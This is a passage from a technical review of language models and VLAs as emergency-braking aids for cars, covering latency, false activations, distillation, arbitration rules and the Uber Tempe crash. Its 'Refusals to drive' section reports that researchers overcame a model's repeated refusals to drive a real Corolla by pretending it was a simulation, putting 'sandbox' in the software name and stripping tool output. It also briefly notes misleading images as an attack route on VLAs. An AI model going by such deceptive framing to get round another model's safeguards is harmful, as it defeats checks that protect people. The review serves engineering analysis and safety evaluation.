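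These delays overstate what a purpose-built system would need, because the models ran in general coding applications and the laptop communicated with the car's computer through a phone hotspot. Each model had only one independent trial, so the ranking could easily change. The leaderboard that Ramabadran and colleagues published in September 2026 lists the same results for Astra and Fable, with no further runs of either. Newer models may well do better. The trials did not test emergency braking directly, but they show that strong performance on digital tasks does not by itself make a model quick enough for it.

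### Refusals to drive

A model can also fail to answer in time by refusing the task. During development, GPT-6 Astra often declined to drive, while Sol drove with the same prompts and tools.

The wording of the tools' output strongly affected whether Astra drove. Astra sometimes drove after a prompt told it plainly that it was controlling a real Corolla. It consistently refused when the prompt told it to trust the tool's output and that output identified a physical vehicle. Assurances about the licensed driver, the earlier supervised runs and the team's approval of every path only made it refuse sooner. In 16 conversations, Ramabadran and colleagues told Astra to act without deliberating once it received the start signal. It drove in none of them, and in 12 it refused before the signal came.

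The researchers pretended that the car was a simulation, which worked for some models until they concluded from the images that the scene was real. The researchers finally reduced the tool output to basic readings, put the word "sandbox" in the name of the control software, and described the task as a series of practical steps. All four models then drove on every attempt. The researchers observed this during development, not in a controlled experiment, so it is unclear which change mattered.

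Astra sometimes reported that it was ready and then refused at the start signal. Refusing to drive a car by remote command may be sensible, but this inconsistency is worrying for an emergency brake, because a successful check beforehand would not guarantee an answer when the car needed to brake. In another test that Ramabadran and colleagues cite, the same model refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions for a robot arm.

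Dual-AEB is less exposed to this problem because its braking signal is a number, not a free-form reply. Any system that relies on free-form replies needs a safe default for when one is missing. The Corolla braked when a command expired, whereas the simulated cars in Huang and colleagues' deadline tests kept repeating the old command.

### Pairing a slow model with a fast system

The simplest remedy is to let a conventional brake act at once while the language model computes its answer. This preserves the response to sudden emergencies but limits the model's ability to correct a false activation. If the brake wrongly triggers at 50 km/h and the model takes 1.21 seconds to cancel it, a car braking at 8 m/s² will have slowed to about 15 km/h. The cancellation prevents a complete stop, but a driver close behind has already had to respond to most of the braking.

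Making the brake wait for the model's approval would avoid the unnecessary braking, but it would add the model's full delay to every real emergency, raising the TTC needed at 50 km/h from 0.87 to 2.08 seconds. As long as the model is slow, any arrangement of the two parts will result in either unnecessary braking or delayed braking.

In a closer pairing, a small, fast network uses the large model's internal representation of the scene. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) started with LMDrive, a vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters. LMDrive takes 89 milliseconds per step, but the simulator expected a command every 50 milliseconds, so LMDrive skipped every second step and repeated its last command. The researchers stored the large model's internal state, updated it every 0.2 seconds, and trained a network of 337 million parameters to combine it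 with the newest image. Computing a command then took 32 milliseconds.

The car completed an average of 94% of each route, up from 37%, but collisions with other vehicles rose from 3.2 to 11.2 per kilometre. Part of this increase may be because the car reached busier stretches that the original system never got to. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the small network had not learned to handle such traffic safely.

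The new network still completed 82% of the route when run at the old, slower rate, so most of the improvement came from the network rather than from more recent commands. Responding more often did reduce red-light violations by a third, from 10.4 to 6.9 per kilometre. The study is small, with two simulated runs of each main version, but it gives clear reason not to treat a shorter delay as proof of safer driving.

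### Acting before the emergency

Planning ahead gives a slow model more time. SACA does this by preparing responses to forecast scenes and reusing stored responses, but it can prepare only for hazards it can forecast. It could not forecast a pedestrian who appears from behind a van when the car is 1.5 seconds away.

A model could still help by slowing the car wherever such a surprise is likely. If it had already slowed the car to 30 km/h after detecting children near the parked vans, the TTC for the same pedestrian 20.8 metres ahead would be 2.5 seconds. Braking would need only 0.52 seconds of that, leaving almost two seconds for a decision instead of 0.63. A conventional brake could then stop the car comfortably without the model. The journey would take longer, though, because the car would also slow down for vans with nobody behind them.

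This is probably the best use of a model that takes a second or more to answer, because a late answer reduces the benefit but does not disable the brake.

### Shorter answers, smaller models and distillation

A smaller model can save time, and Dual-AEB lost little accuracy when its language model had half a billion parameters instead of seven billion, but size is a poor guide to delay. In Huang and colleagues' timings, a world model with eight billion parameters took 0.49 seconds and a VLA with three billion took 4.1 seconds. LMDrive is 14 times as large as Dual-AEB's small model and much faster, even though it ran on a consumer graphics card. LMDrive computes the car's future positions in a single pass, while Dual-AEB writes its answers one token at a time.

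Cutting the text is therefore likely to save more time than shrinking the model. But it also removes the step-by-step descriptions that seem to improve Dual-AEB's decisions, and leaves investigators no written account of a mistake.

Distillation goes further by training a small network to reproduce a large model's judgements, so that the car no longer needs the large model. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model to label every tenth frame of simulated driving as safe or unsafe, then trained a small classifier on those labels. The classifier works on the internal state of a network that predicts how the scene will develop, so it can also check for danger up to 50 frames ahead.

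It took 9.4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2.9 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which the researchers accessed over the internet. It was less accurate than GPT-5-mini both in familiar kinds of scene (89.5% against 94.1%) and in variants for which it had only ten training clips (81.3% against 84.8%). It caught more of the unsafe frames in familiar scenes (94.4% against 90.4%), but it also raised some false alarms in normal driving.

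The classifier flagged hazards an average of 2.5 seconds before the onset the researchers had marked. The published average for GPT-5-mini is 0.05 seconds, but its results for the three categories average 0.25 seconds, so 0.05 looks like an error. The lead times are measured in frames and apparently leave out the time each system takes to answer. With that time included, GPT-5-mini's warning would arrive more than 2.5 seconds after the onset, while the classifier's lead time would barely change.

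Distillation narrows the range of situations the system can recognise. Cheng and colleagues trained the classifier on three kinds: approaching emergency vehicles, construction zones and stopped school buses. It has no evident way to recognise a face on a truck's advertisement or anything else unusual outside its training, although handling the unexpected was the main reason for wanting a language model. The tests took place entirely in simulation, on a workstation. For a known list of hazards, though, distillation is the most convincing remedy here, because it removes almost all of the delay with a modest loss of accuracy.

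### On-board or cloud computing

A model in the cloud can run on chips that would not fit in a car. Dual-AEB's fastest version took 0.31 seconds on the data-centre chip and 1.21 seconds on the vehicle chip, so a cloud service could answer sooner if sending the images and receiving the reply took less than 0.9 seconds.

A cloud model needs a network connection, which nobody can guarantee. Cheng and colleagues' cloud model had a median response time of 2.9 seconds, and one request in 20 took longer than 3.7 seconds. These times include both network delay and the model's computing time, without separating the two. In a tunnel or an area without coverage, the answer might not arrive at all.

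Running the model on board avoids the network but limits it to a weaker chip, which it may have to share with the rest of the driving software. A carmaker could reserve a chip for the model, but the car would cost more and use more power. On-board computing is still the only reasonable choice for any decision that must arrive within half a second. The cloud is better suited to advice that can arrive late, such as a warning about roadworks several streets ahead.

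## How often would a language model miss an emergency or brake for nothing?

In tests resembling emergency braking, language models have missed between 6% and 89% of emergencies. The models that missed fewer usually called for braking more often when nothing was wrong. These false activations matter most in ordinary driving, because almost all braking decisions occur when there is no emergency.

### From precision to false activations per hour

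Precision depends on how common emergencies are in the test, so Dual-AEB's published precision does not apply directly to the road. The share of safe scenes in which the model brakes is more useful. We can calculate it from Zhang and colleagues' published figures because emergencies made up about a third of their samples.

Take 300 samples from the accident videos, 100 of them emergencies. The smaller model had a recall of 73.8%, so it brakes correctly in about 74. Its precision was 72.9%, so those 74 are 72.9% of all its decisions to brake, which makes about 101 in total. The other 27 fall on the 200 samples that needed no emergency braking, a false-positive rate of about 14%. In general, with recall *R*, precision *P* and a share of emergencies *π*,

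false-positive rate = *R* × (1 − *P*)/*P* × *π*/(1 − *π*).

The table shows this formula applied to all three systems in the study. It gives the share of emergencies each system missed, then the share of other scenes in which it braked.

| System | Accident videos: missed / false | Simulation: missed / false |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO-AEB | 61% / 54% | 33% / 26% |
| Language model, 0.5 billion parameters | 26% / 14% | 6% / 25% |
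| Language model, 7 billion parameters | 25% / 13% | 7% / 23% |

On the accident videos, YOLO-AEB braked more often in scenes that did not need it (54%) than in emergencies (39%). Deciding at random would have done better, so beating this baseline is only weak evidence that a model brakes well.

At one decision every 2.5 seconds, the model makes 1,440 decisions an hour. If 14% of them were false activations, the car would brake hard for nothing about 200 times an hour, or once every 18 seconds.

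Suppose, for illustration, that one real emergency occurs every 100 hours. The model makes 144,000 decisions in that time. At the same rates, it would have a 74% chance of catching the emergency and would brake falsely almost 20,000 times. For half of its activations to be correct, it could brake falsely only about once in 195,000 decisions. By comparison, Li Auto's braking network made more than 100 correct activations for each false one.

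However, ordinary driving should be much easier than these samples. Half of the scenes that needed no emergency braking were "early warning" scenes, in which a hazard was already developing. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the 27 false activations came from those scenes. If all of them did, the false activation rate in normal scenes would be zero. Many of the normal samples probably also came from videos that ended in a crash, while in most real driving nothing is about to happen.

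### Warnings in ordinary driving

Safe driving clips provide a more direct test. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general-purpose models on 481 videos that lead to an accident and 259 safe ones, from homes, workplaces and care settings as well as roads. Every 0.3 seconds, the model received the last three seconds of video and its own notes on the scene, then decided whether to warn. Its instructions were to warn only about a concrete, visible risk that required immediate action.

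Human annotators marked when each danger first became visible. On the strictest measure, a model's first warning had to name the right hazard and come after that moment but at least one second before the accident. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this in 20.0% of all accident videos. Models that scored higher on this measure also tended to warn in more of the safe videos, with a correlation of 0.64.

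The table shows the driving results for seven of the models, based on 105 safe clips and 201 accident clips.

| Model | Safe clips with a warning | Average warnings per safe clip | Accident clips with any warning at least 1 s ahead | First warning well timed | Well timed and right hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.1% | 29.2 | 98.0% | 8.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.6% | 63.6 | 79.1% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
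| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 38.9 | 84.6% | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.0% | 6.7 | 53.7% | 19.4% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.4% | 8.3 | 53.2% | 16.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.3% | 13.2 | 33.8% | 12.9% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.4% | 2.3 | 10.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% |

Every model warned in roughly the same share of safe clips as accident clips. The safe clips were longer, which gave the models more chances to warn and biased the comparison somewhat against them. Even so, a warning from any of them was very weak evidence that a crash was coming.

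A safe clip lasted 36 seconds on average, or about 120 decisions. Claude Opus 4.7 therefore warned in about a third of its decisions during ordinary driving, GPT-5.4 in 7% and Gemma in 2%. These rates can't be read directly as false activation rates, because a warning requires less certainty than an emergency stop. But they give less reason to expect that Dual-AEB's 14% would fall to almost zero on an ordinary road.

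Some of the early warnings may also have been reasonable. When the onset of a danger was ambiguous, the annotators chose the later moment, so a cautious model could be penalized for warning slightly before that moment. This can't explain the warnings in clips where reviewers had found no danger.

The same models did better on home and surveillance videos, where Claude Opus 4.7 warned in 22.7% of safe clips and timed its first warning well in 56.2% of accident clips. Zhao and colleagues suggest that danger at home usually looks abnormal, such as open flames, whereas traffic before a crash looks much like normal traffic. To tell dangerous traffic from safe traffic, a model would have to judge where each road user is heading.

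An older test showed a similar gap between knowledge and perception. In *Methodology and Benchmark for Automated Driving Theory Test of Large Language Models*, Pei, Wu and colleagues gave models the two parts of the UK's theory test for learner drivers. GPT-4o passed the multiple-choice part with 88%. Both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini failed the hazard perception part, which uses videos, and fewer than one in five of the hazards they reported were real. The models in PaSBench-Video are newer, but they also predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

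### Catching more emergencies by braking more often

*MoRAL* tries to avoid making the language model judge distance from a photograph. Its software combines laser scanner and radar measurements into an overhead picture of the 100 by 100 metres around the car. Colour shows how far away each object is, from yellow within 5 metres to purple beyond 40. The shape of each cluster of laser points indicates the kind of object. Radar measurements appear as wedges, which are red for approaching objects, blue for receding ones, and larger for higher speeds. The model also receives the front camera image.

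The researchers trained a model with two billion parameters to read this picture and then choose one of four actions: maintain speed, monitor, brake or brake hard. The correct answer was to brake hard whenever the time to collision was below 1.5 seconds. They compared this model with one four times as large that had not been trained this way.

The larger model caught 10.8% of emergencies and missed 89.2%. The trained model caught 47.8% (77 of 161), but it also braked unnecessarily more often. When a milder action was correct, the untrained model wrongly chose emergency braking in 9–13% of cases and the trained model in 37–48%, depending on which action was correct.

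Neither model, then, was much more likely to apply emergency braking in an emergency than without one. Training made the model brake hard much more often, but barely better at choosing when to. The trained model chose the correct action 30.6% of the time, compared with 25% for picking one of the four at random. The researchers call it unsuitable for unsupervised use, even as an adviser.

The 89.2% is weak evidence of what a larger model could do with training. More than half of the tested model's answers were degenerate, and in an earlier check it reported an empty scene on 79% of frames. The researchers had not taught it what the colours and wedges meant, and they did not test a trained version of the same size.

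The picture also limits how well the model can judge distance. The trained model named the right distance band about 70% of the time between 5 and 20 metres, but only 23% of the time between 30 and 40 metres and 4% between 40 and 50. A TTC of 1.5 seconds corresponds to a gap of 21 metres at 50 km/h, but 42 metres at 100 km/h, a distance at which the model rarely named the right band.

### Missing a hazard in plain view

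A model can also miss an emergency when the hazard is easy to see. Theodoridis and colleagues inserted pedestrians and cars into real driving scenes, and an ordinary object detector found them in 99.3% of the front-camera images. AutoVLA, the VLA that scored about 98 on NAVSIM's TTC term, hardly reacted to them. With a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, its plans were safe less than one percentage point more often than its plans for the same scenes without the pedestrian. For a stationary car, the difference was about three points.

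Newer models are not always better at this. On scenes from Nvidia's own driving data, a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead raised the share of safe plans by 36 percentage points for Alpamayo 1.5 but only 16 for its successor, Alpamayo 2.

### What filtering costs

LSRE, the small classifier that Cheng and colleagues trained on a language model's judgements, gives each frame a safety score. With a single threshold, small fluctuations around it can switch the alarm on and off. To reduce these brief false alarms, the researchers used two thresholds, a method called hysteresis. The alarm starts only when the score falls below the lower threshold and stops only when it rises above the upper one.

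In 30 minutes of simulated normal driving, this cut the share of frames with a false alarm from 8.29% to 0.98%. At ten frames a second, the number of such frames fell from about 1,490 to about 176. The researchers do not report how the 176 frames were spread out. They could be one false alarm of about 18 seconds or dozens of short ones, and the difference affects whether the rate is acceptable because each separate alarm could trigger the brakes.

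Filtering delays the alarm. Suppose the score falls steadily from +1 to −1 over one second as a hazard develops. A single threshold at 0 raises the alarm after 0.5 seconds, and a lower threshold of −0.2 raises it after 0.6. At 50 km/h, the car travels another 1.4 metres in the extra 0.1 seconds. Cheng and colleagues did not measure the filter's delay separately, but for hazards that develop over several seconds, the benefit of filtering probably outweighs the delay.

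Requiring two decisions in a row to brake works much worse for a slow model than for a fast one. It adds a delay of 0.1 seconds at ten decisions a second, but 2.5 seconds at Dual-AEB's interval. If errors were independent, it would cut Dual-AEB's false-positive rate on the accident videos from 14% to about 2%, but it would also cut recall from 74% to 54%.

But errors in successive frames are not independent, so a filter removes brief errors but not persistent ones. A poster that looks like a pedestrian in one frame will probably look like one in the next. In PaSBench-Video, Gemma warned in only 11% of safe driving clips, but when it did warn, it gave about 20 warnings per clip on average.

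*Observe Before You Alert* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model chooses once a second to stay silent, observe or alert. An alert is correct only in the last five seconds before the event. Observing lets the model register a possible hazard without acting on it, which suits a warning system better than emergency braking, where the model has half a second to decide.

### Misjudged distance and speed

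Models are poor at judging distance and closing speed from images. In *Speed in the Blind Spot*, Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026) asked ten models whether a marked vehicle was stopped, moving slowly (up to 18 km/h) or moving faster. The best model scored 43%, averaged over the three classes, compared with 33% for guessing. The models did not consistently do better with five frames than with one, and they made little use of the order of the frames.

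The models' answers for the car's own speed were off by 10 to 17 km/h on average, while a simple readout of their internal state was off by only about 5 km/h. This suggests that a braking signal taken from the internal state, as in Dual-AEB, may be more accurate than a written answer.

A model that misjudges speed by 10 km/h can miss an emergency. If a car is doing 50 km/h and a stationary obstacle is 20 metres away, the TTC is 1.4 seconds and stopping takes 4.8 m/s² of deceleration. A model that estimates the speed at 40 km/h would put the TTC at 1.8 seconds and the required deceleration at 3.1 m/s², which is closer to ordinary firm braking. The car can give the model its own speed, but the model also needs the speeds of other road users. In Theodoridis and colleagues' scenes from Nvidia's data, Alpamayo 1.5 described stationary cars as stationary only a third of the time, and Alpamayo 2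 only a quarter of the time. *TimeBlind* (2026) illustrates mistakes made by several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and one of the common mistakes is failing to detect a change of speed.

Research outside driving suggests that false alarms can come from misjudged distances. In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), a model judged whether a robot was about to hit a person. Its distance estimates correlated only weakly with the measured distances (0.24), and it underestimated the distance in all 16 false alarms in one task. Its final answer matched its own estimates in 49 of 50 clips, so better measurements would probably have fixed most of those errors.

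Better measurements would have helped less in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which tested models on hazards at construction sites. Of 263 false alarms in scenes where the objects were far apart, 154 occurred even though the model's internal state correctly indicated the distance. The model had apparently learned to treat certain combinations of objects as dangerous regardless of the distance between them. A driving model that did the same might brake for any child near a road.

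Models also report hazards that don't exist or identify the wrong one. Zhao and colleagues classified 504 warnings, from all kinds of video, that were well timed but gave the wrong reason. In 37%, the model picked the wrong object of the right type, and in 34% it named a different type of object, such as a pedestrian instead of a car. Another 11% concerned glare, poor visibility or camera faults. Only 4% cited hazards that did not exist anywhere in the scene, so confusion between real objects seems to be the bigger problem, at least when the timing is right.

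### Wording, language and misleading images

The words in a prompt can change a model's decision even when the scene stays the same. Bao, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Probing Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving Behavior*, described routine traffic situations to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 in English, Chinese or French. Their estimates imply that prompting in Chinese rather than English made a forceful merge onto a freeway roughly 11 percentage points more likely, and prompting in French made it roughly 14 points more likely. Telling the model that the passenger was in a hurry also made it more assertive.

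These were written descriptions without images, and none involved emergency braking. The effect was also far from universal. When a pedestrian stood near a crossing, all three models almost always chose to slow down and watch. The study's text and table contradict each other about how Chinese affected yielding to a merging vehicle.

A manufacturer would presumably use one fixed prompt, which would remove the variation between drives. But the wording would still set how readily the car brakes, much as a TTC threshold does, and its effect is harder to predict. In the construction-site study, removing the descriptive words from the prompt led the model to answer "hazard" whatever the image showed. The manufacturer would therefore need to repeat the safety tests after any change to the prompt.

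The survey by Li and colleagues explains that attackers can influence a VLA through what its cameras see as well as through text. A misleading sign or image could in principle make a car brake for nothing or ignore a real hazard. It would not change the distance a radar measures, which is a good reason to keep that measurement independent of the model.

### Does it help to supply TTC as text?

If models judge distance and speed badly, the car could measure them and put the measurements in the prompt. *Developing a Risk Recognition System Based on a Large Language Model* (2025) tested this with GPT-4 in the CARLA simulator. In the simulated scenario, a child runs out from behind a parked vehicle at 5 m/s, about 30 metres ahead. GPT-4 received a camera image, a list of nearby objects with their distance and time to collision (TTC), and the car's own speed and controls. It answered yes or no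 to whether the situation was dangerous.

With GPT-4, the car stayed at least 11.8 metres from the child, compared with 6.2 metres for the simulator's default driver. The lowest TTC was 0.38 seconds, compared with 0.04. The study covers only this scenario and includes no run of GPT-4 without the TTC text, so it can't show that the text made the difference.

The time-to-collision (TTC) values are also hard to believe. The default driver's distance of 6.2 metres and TTC of 0.04 seconds are both for the moment 1.7 seconds after the start of control. Together they imply a closing speed of 155 m/s, or almost 560 km/h. The researchers must have calculated TTC in some other way or made an error.

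Winter and colleagues provide better evidence about how models use measurements in the prompt. When they included the car's own speed in the prompt, Qwen3-VL's score for classifying that speed rose from 41% to 82%. It still made mistakes even with the answer in the prompt. When they supplied a wrong speed, the models they tested tended to follow the text instead of the video, and their scores dropped sharply.

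*MoRAL* reports the same behavior. An early version of the model copied numbers from the accompanying text instead of learning to read the sensor picture, so the researchers trained it to read the picture first.

Supplying TTC therefore probably helps when the number is right, but it makes the model a less independent check. If a radar reflection gives a false TTC of 0.8 seconds, the conventional brake will react to it, and a model that relies on the supplied number is likely to make the same mistake. When the TTC is accurate, the conventional brake can apply a threshold to it without the model. The model is more useful for judging whether the detected object is really an obstacle, which requires using the image.

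### Scenes that models recognise well

Language models do much better when the danger lies in the meaning of a scene. Cheng and colleagues published separate results for GPT-5-mini, which had no special training, in each of their three situations and in a second version of each that looked different. The table gives the share of unsafe frames that GPT-5-mini caught, followed by the share of safe frames it wrongly flagged. The second figure is calculated from the reported accuracy, recall and number of safe frames.

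| Situation | First version: caught / false alarms | Second version: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle approaching from behind | 84% / 2% | 99% / 9% |
| Roadworks | 90% / 0.3% | 74% / 14% |
| Stopped school bus | 97% / 2% | 96% / 28% |

In the first version, GPT-5-mini caught most of the danger and raised very few false alarms in situations for which a conventional brake has no rule. This is the best measured evidence that these models are promising. But the result is fragile, because false alarms rose from 2% to 28% in the second version, where the scene looked different but the rule about school buses was the same. A car would also normally yield or slow down in these situations rather than make an emergency stop.

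For imminent collisions, a specialised video model may be the better choice even in unusual scenes. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) compares such a model, BADAS-2.0, with a vision-language model trained on 479,214 clips. On 888 clips of rare situations, BADAS-2.0 scored 0.964 and the vision-language model 0.817 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. BADAS-2.0's developers ran the comparison themselves. The vision-language model had only two billion parameters, and a larger one might narrow the gap.

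Training can also correct some of the missed emergencies. Theodoridis and colleagues briefly retrained only the part of ReCogDrive that outputs its trajectory. The model had barely reacted to inserted obstacles, but it learned to brake hard for them. It also did so in fully real scenes and for kinds of object that were not in the retraining data, and its normal driving changed little. The rest of the network evidently held enough information about the hazard, but ordinary driving data had given the model too few examples of stopping for one.

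## Which should prevail when the model and the conventional brake disagree?

The safest default is to brake if either the model or the conventional brake calls for it. But this rule also triggers braking for almost every false alarm from either system, which is a serious drawback because the models tested so far brake so readily. The right choice depends on both systems' error rates and on whether they make the same mistakes.

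### Three rules and their error rates

Suppose the conventional brake misses 10% of emergencies and brakes in 1% of harmless situations, such as passing a van parked close to the lane. The model misses 25% of emergencies and brakes in 5% of harmless situations. These numbers are invented, but they are more favorable to the model than most test results so far. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so the model is no more likely to miss an emergency that the conventional brake misses than one it catches.

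If either system can trigger braking, the car misses an emergency only when both systems miss it, which happens in 0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5% of emergencies. Neither system triggers braking in 0.99 × 0.95 = 94.05% of harmless situations, and the other 5.95% result in false activations.

If the car brakes only when both systems detect an emergency, it responds to 0.90 × 0.75 = 67.5% of emergencies and misses 32.5%. A false activation happens only if both systems falsely detect an emergency at the same time, so the false activation rate falls to 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05%.

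| Rule | Missed emergencies | False activations |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional brake alone | 10% | 1% |
| The model decides | 25% | 5% |
| Brake if either says so | 2.5% | 5.95% |
| Brake only if both say so | 32.5% | 0.05% |

Letting the model decide makes no sense here, because the conventional brake is better on both measures. The choice among the other rules depends on how common harmless situations are and how much harm a false activation does.

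Over 100 emergencies and 10,000 harmless situations, the "either" rule misses 7.5 fewer emergencies than the conventional brake alone but causes 495 more false activations. That is worthwhile only if 66 false activations do less harm than one missed emergency. The "both" rule causes 95 fewer false activations than the conventional brake alone but misses 22.5 more emergencies, so it is worthwhile only if about four false activations do more harm than one missed emergency. If one missed emergency does as much harm as some number of false activations between about four and 66, the conventional brake does best without the model.

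In the large Honda investigation, about one in 60 reports of false braking involved a crash. The true share is probably lower, since owners are more likely to report false braking when it leads to a crash. A missed emergency is far more likely to end in a collision, although in an autonomous vehicle the driving software may still brake in time. On these numbers, the "both" rule looks hard to justify, while the "either" rule would do about as much good as harm.

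The result depends on the mix of situations. With 10,000 harmless situations per emergency instead of 100, the "both" rule would be the better choice if about 420 false activations did more harm than one missed emergency. But the 1% and 5% rates are for situations that look at least slightly dangerous, and both rates should be far lower on an empty road.

### Shared sensors and shared mistakes

The 2.5% figure assumes that the two systems' misses are independent, which is unlikely if both use the same camera. Suppose that in 4 of every 100 emergencies, low sun blinds the camera and both systems miss the emergency. In the other 96, the conventional brake misses 6 and the model misses 21, so their overall miss rates are still 10% and 25%. If these remaining misses are independent, both systems miss the same emergency in 6 × 21/96 = 1.3 cases. The "either" rule then misses 5.3% of emergencies,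 more than twice the original 2.5%.

In the worst case, the model misses every emergency that the conventional brake misses. The "either" rule then still misses 10% of emergencies, and the model adds only false activations. Letting the model cancel braking has a similar worst case. If the model repeats all of the conventional brake's false activations, the "both" rule removes none of them and still misses at least 25% of emergencies.

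Two systems can also share an object detector or a tracking program. Wu and colleagues' collision predictor uses the same description of the traffic as the language model it checks, although they call it an independent safety layer. In a real car, one wrong distance measurement could cause errors in both.

Shared software can also give a model more power than its designers intended. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a rule-based checker must approve every trajectory before it reaches the vehicle's controls. If the checker rejects all of the driving network's plans, a vision-language model proposes a recovery manoeuvre, such as braking, creeping forward or reversing. This manoeuvre must pass the same rules, so by design the model cannot overrule the checker.

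But the model also helps correct the list of objects that the checker uses, including by removing false detections. If the model wrongly helps remove a real pedestrian, the rules may allow a path through that person, which amounts to cancelling the brake. The simulated results were good overall, with collisions with pedestrians and animals nearly eliminated, but the checker still isn't independent of the model.

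A third detector, if independent, could bring both error rates below those of the conventional brake alone. If it is as accurate as the conventional brake and the car brakes when at least two of the three systems detect an emergency, the car would miss 5.5% of emergencies and brake falsely in 0.11% of harmless situations. A shared camera would reduce this advantage too.

### The case for letting the model cancel

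False activations can injure people, and the "either" rule leaves in place all those the conventional brake already makes. Only a system with some power to cancel the conventional brake's activations can prevent them.

People may also switch off a brake that annoys them, and it then misses every emergency. If the conventional brake misses 10% of emergencies and one owner in ten switches it off, the fleet misses 19%. However, the evidence that many owners do this is weak. IIHS researchers who checked vehicles at dealerships for a study published in 2018 found front crash prevention switched on in 93% of them.

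Passengers in a robotaxi usually can't switch off the emergency brake, but the company that runs it can, and Uber did.

### Two restricted brakes in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 driven by Uber's experimental software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

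The car had Volvo's own AEB, but Uber disabled it whenever the computer was driving. One reason was that Uber's added radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and might interfere with them. Another was that Volvo's brake module had no way to prioritize between braking commands from the factory AEB and from Uber's software if it received both.

Uber had also restricted its own software's emergency braking. The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and ignored her earlier positions after each change, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

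Uber's software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. A function called *action suppression* then held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms.

The car was travelling at about 43 mph (69 km/h). At that speed, a car braking at 8 m/s² must start braking by a TTC of 1.2 seconds to stop in time, so the car had no time to spare. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so reaching the maximum of 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake as hard as possible to reduce the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

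Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its AEB switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, so the results deserve some caution, but the difference from 39 mph is large.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and that Uber's poor safety management contributed. The braking restrictions still show that suppressing false alarms can be dangerous. Action suppression worked like a "both" rule because the system had to detect an emergency and then make a further check before it could brake. A language model that takes a second to confirm each braking decision would cause the same delay. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and kept Volvo's AEB on during computer control.

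### The case for letting the model only add braking

Because an add-only model cannot release the brake, engineers can rely on the conventional brake's record before they understand every way the model might fail. The add-only rule also fits the evidence from Dual-AEB, which probably reduced collisions mostly through extra braking.

Timing is another reason. Extra braking that comes half a second late can still prevent a collision or make it less severe, but by the time a late cancellation takes effect, the driver behind has already had to react.

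Letting the model add braking causes more false activations, but the car need not brake at full force when only the model triggers it. Suppose the model can brake at no more than 3 m/s², while the conventional system can still brake as hard as the tyres allow. After one second of the gentler braking, a car doing 50 km/h has slowed to 39 km/h, and its remaining stopping distance at 8 m/s² has fallen from 12 metres to 7.4. If the model was wrong, the car has lost 11 km/h, and a driver behind could avoid a collision more easily than in a full emergency stop.

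The same idea could limit the damage from cancelling the conventional system's braking. If the model classifies hard braking as a likely false alarm, it could reduce it to gentle braking instead of releasing the brake. The car would still slow down if the model was wrong, although it might not stop in time.

Whichever system has priority needs a firm veto, because a more heavily weighted vote can still lose. *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Azarafza, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines recommendations from four software agents, responsible for safety (weight 5.0), the wider situation (2.25), planning (1.44) and comfort (0.8). Before adjustments for confidence and for conflicts already won, the safety agent outweighs the other three together by 5.0 to 4.49. If its confidence fell to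 80% while theirs stayed at 100%, it would lose by 4.0 to 4.49.

Azarafza and colleagues avoid this problem for stops by having the car stop if the safety or situation agent recommends it with enough confidence, whatever the other agents recommend. The safety agent uses fixed rules and treats a TTC below 1.5 seconds as an emergency. Language models were used only during development. One suggested improvements to the training of the driving networks, and another wrote driving rules, about 100 of which the researchers put into the safety agent. These rules give the car some of a language model's general knowledge without any delay, but only for the situations they cover.

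### GatedVLA: a brake that can only slow the driver

GatedVLA, which Hiratsuka and colleagues built for a driving competition, is the clearest test of an add-only rule, but it reverses the roles. The conventional brake can only slow the VLA down.

An object detector looks for the nearest obstacle within 1.3 metres of the car's planned path. The brake estimates the gap *d* in metres and the closing speed *c* in metres per second, then calculates a margin:

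*g* = *d* − 2.5 − 0.4*c*.

This subtracts a 2.5-metre safety gap and the distance the car closes during 0.4 seconds of delay. The required deceleration is

*a* = *c*²/(2*g*).

The brake intervenes if *a* is above 3 m/s² or no margin is left. It slows the car at 1.2 times the required deceleration, kept between 3 and 8 m/s², until the car matches the obstacle's estimated speed. It also prevents the car from speeding up if the TTC is below 3 seconds.

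When a car doing 50 km/h approaches a stationary obstacle, the rule first triggers at a gap of about 40 metres, or a TTC of 2.9 seconds, and commands a deceleration of only 3.6 m/s². If the obstacle first appears 20 metres ahead, the car brakes at the full 8 m/s². Much of this brake's activity is therefore ordinary early braking that the VLA should have planned.

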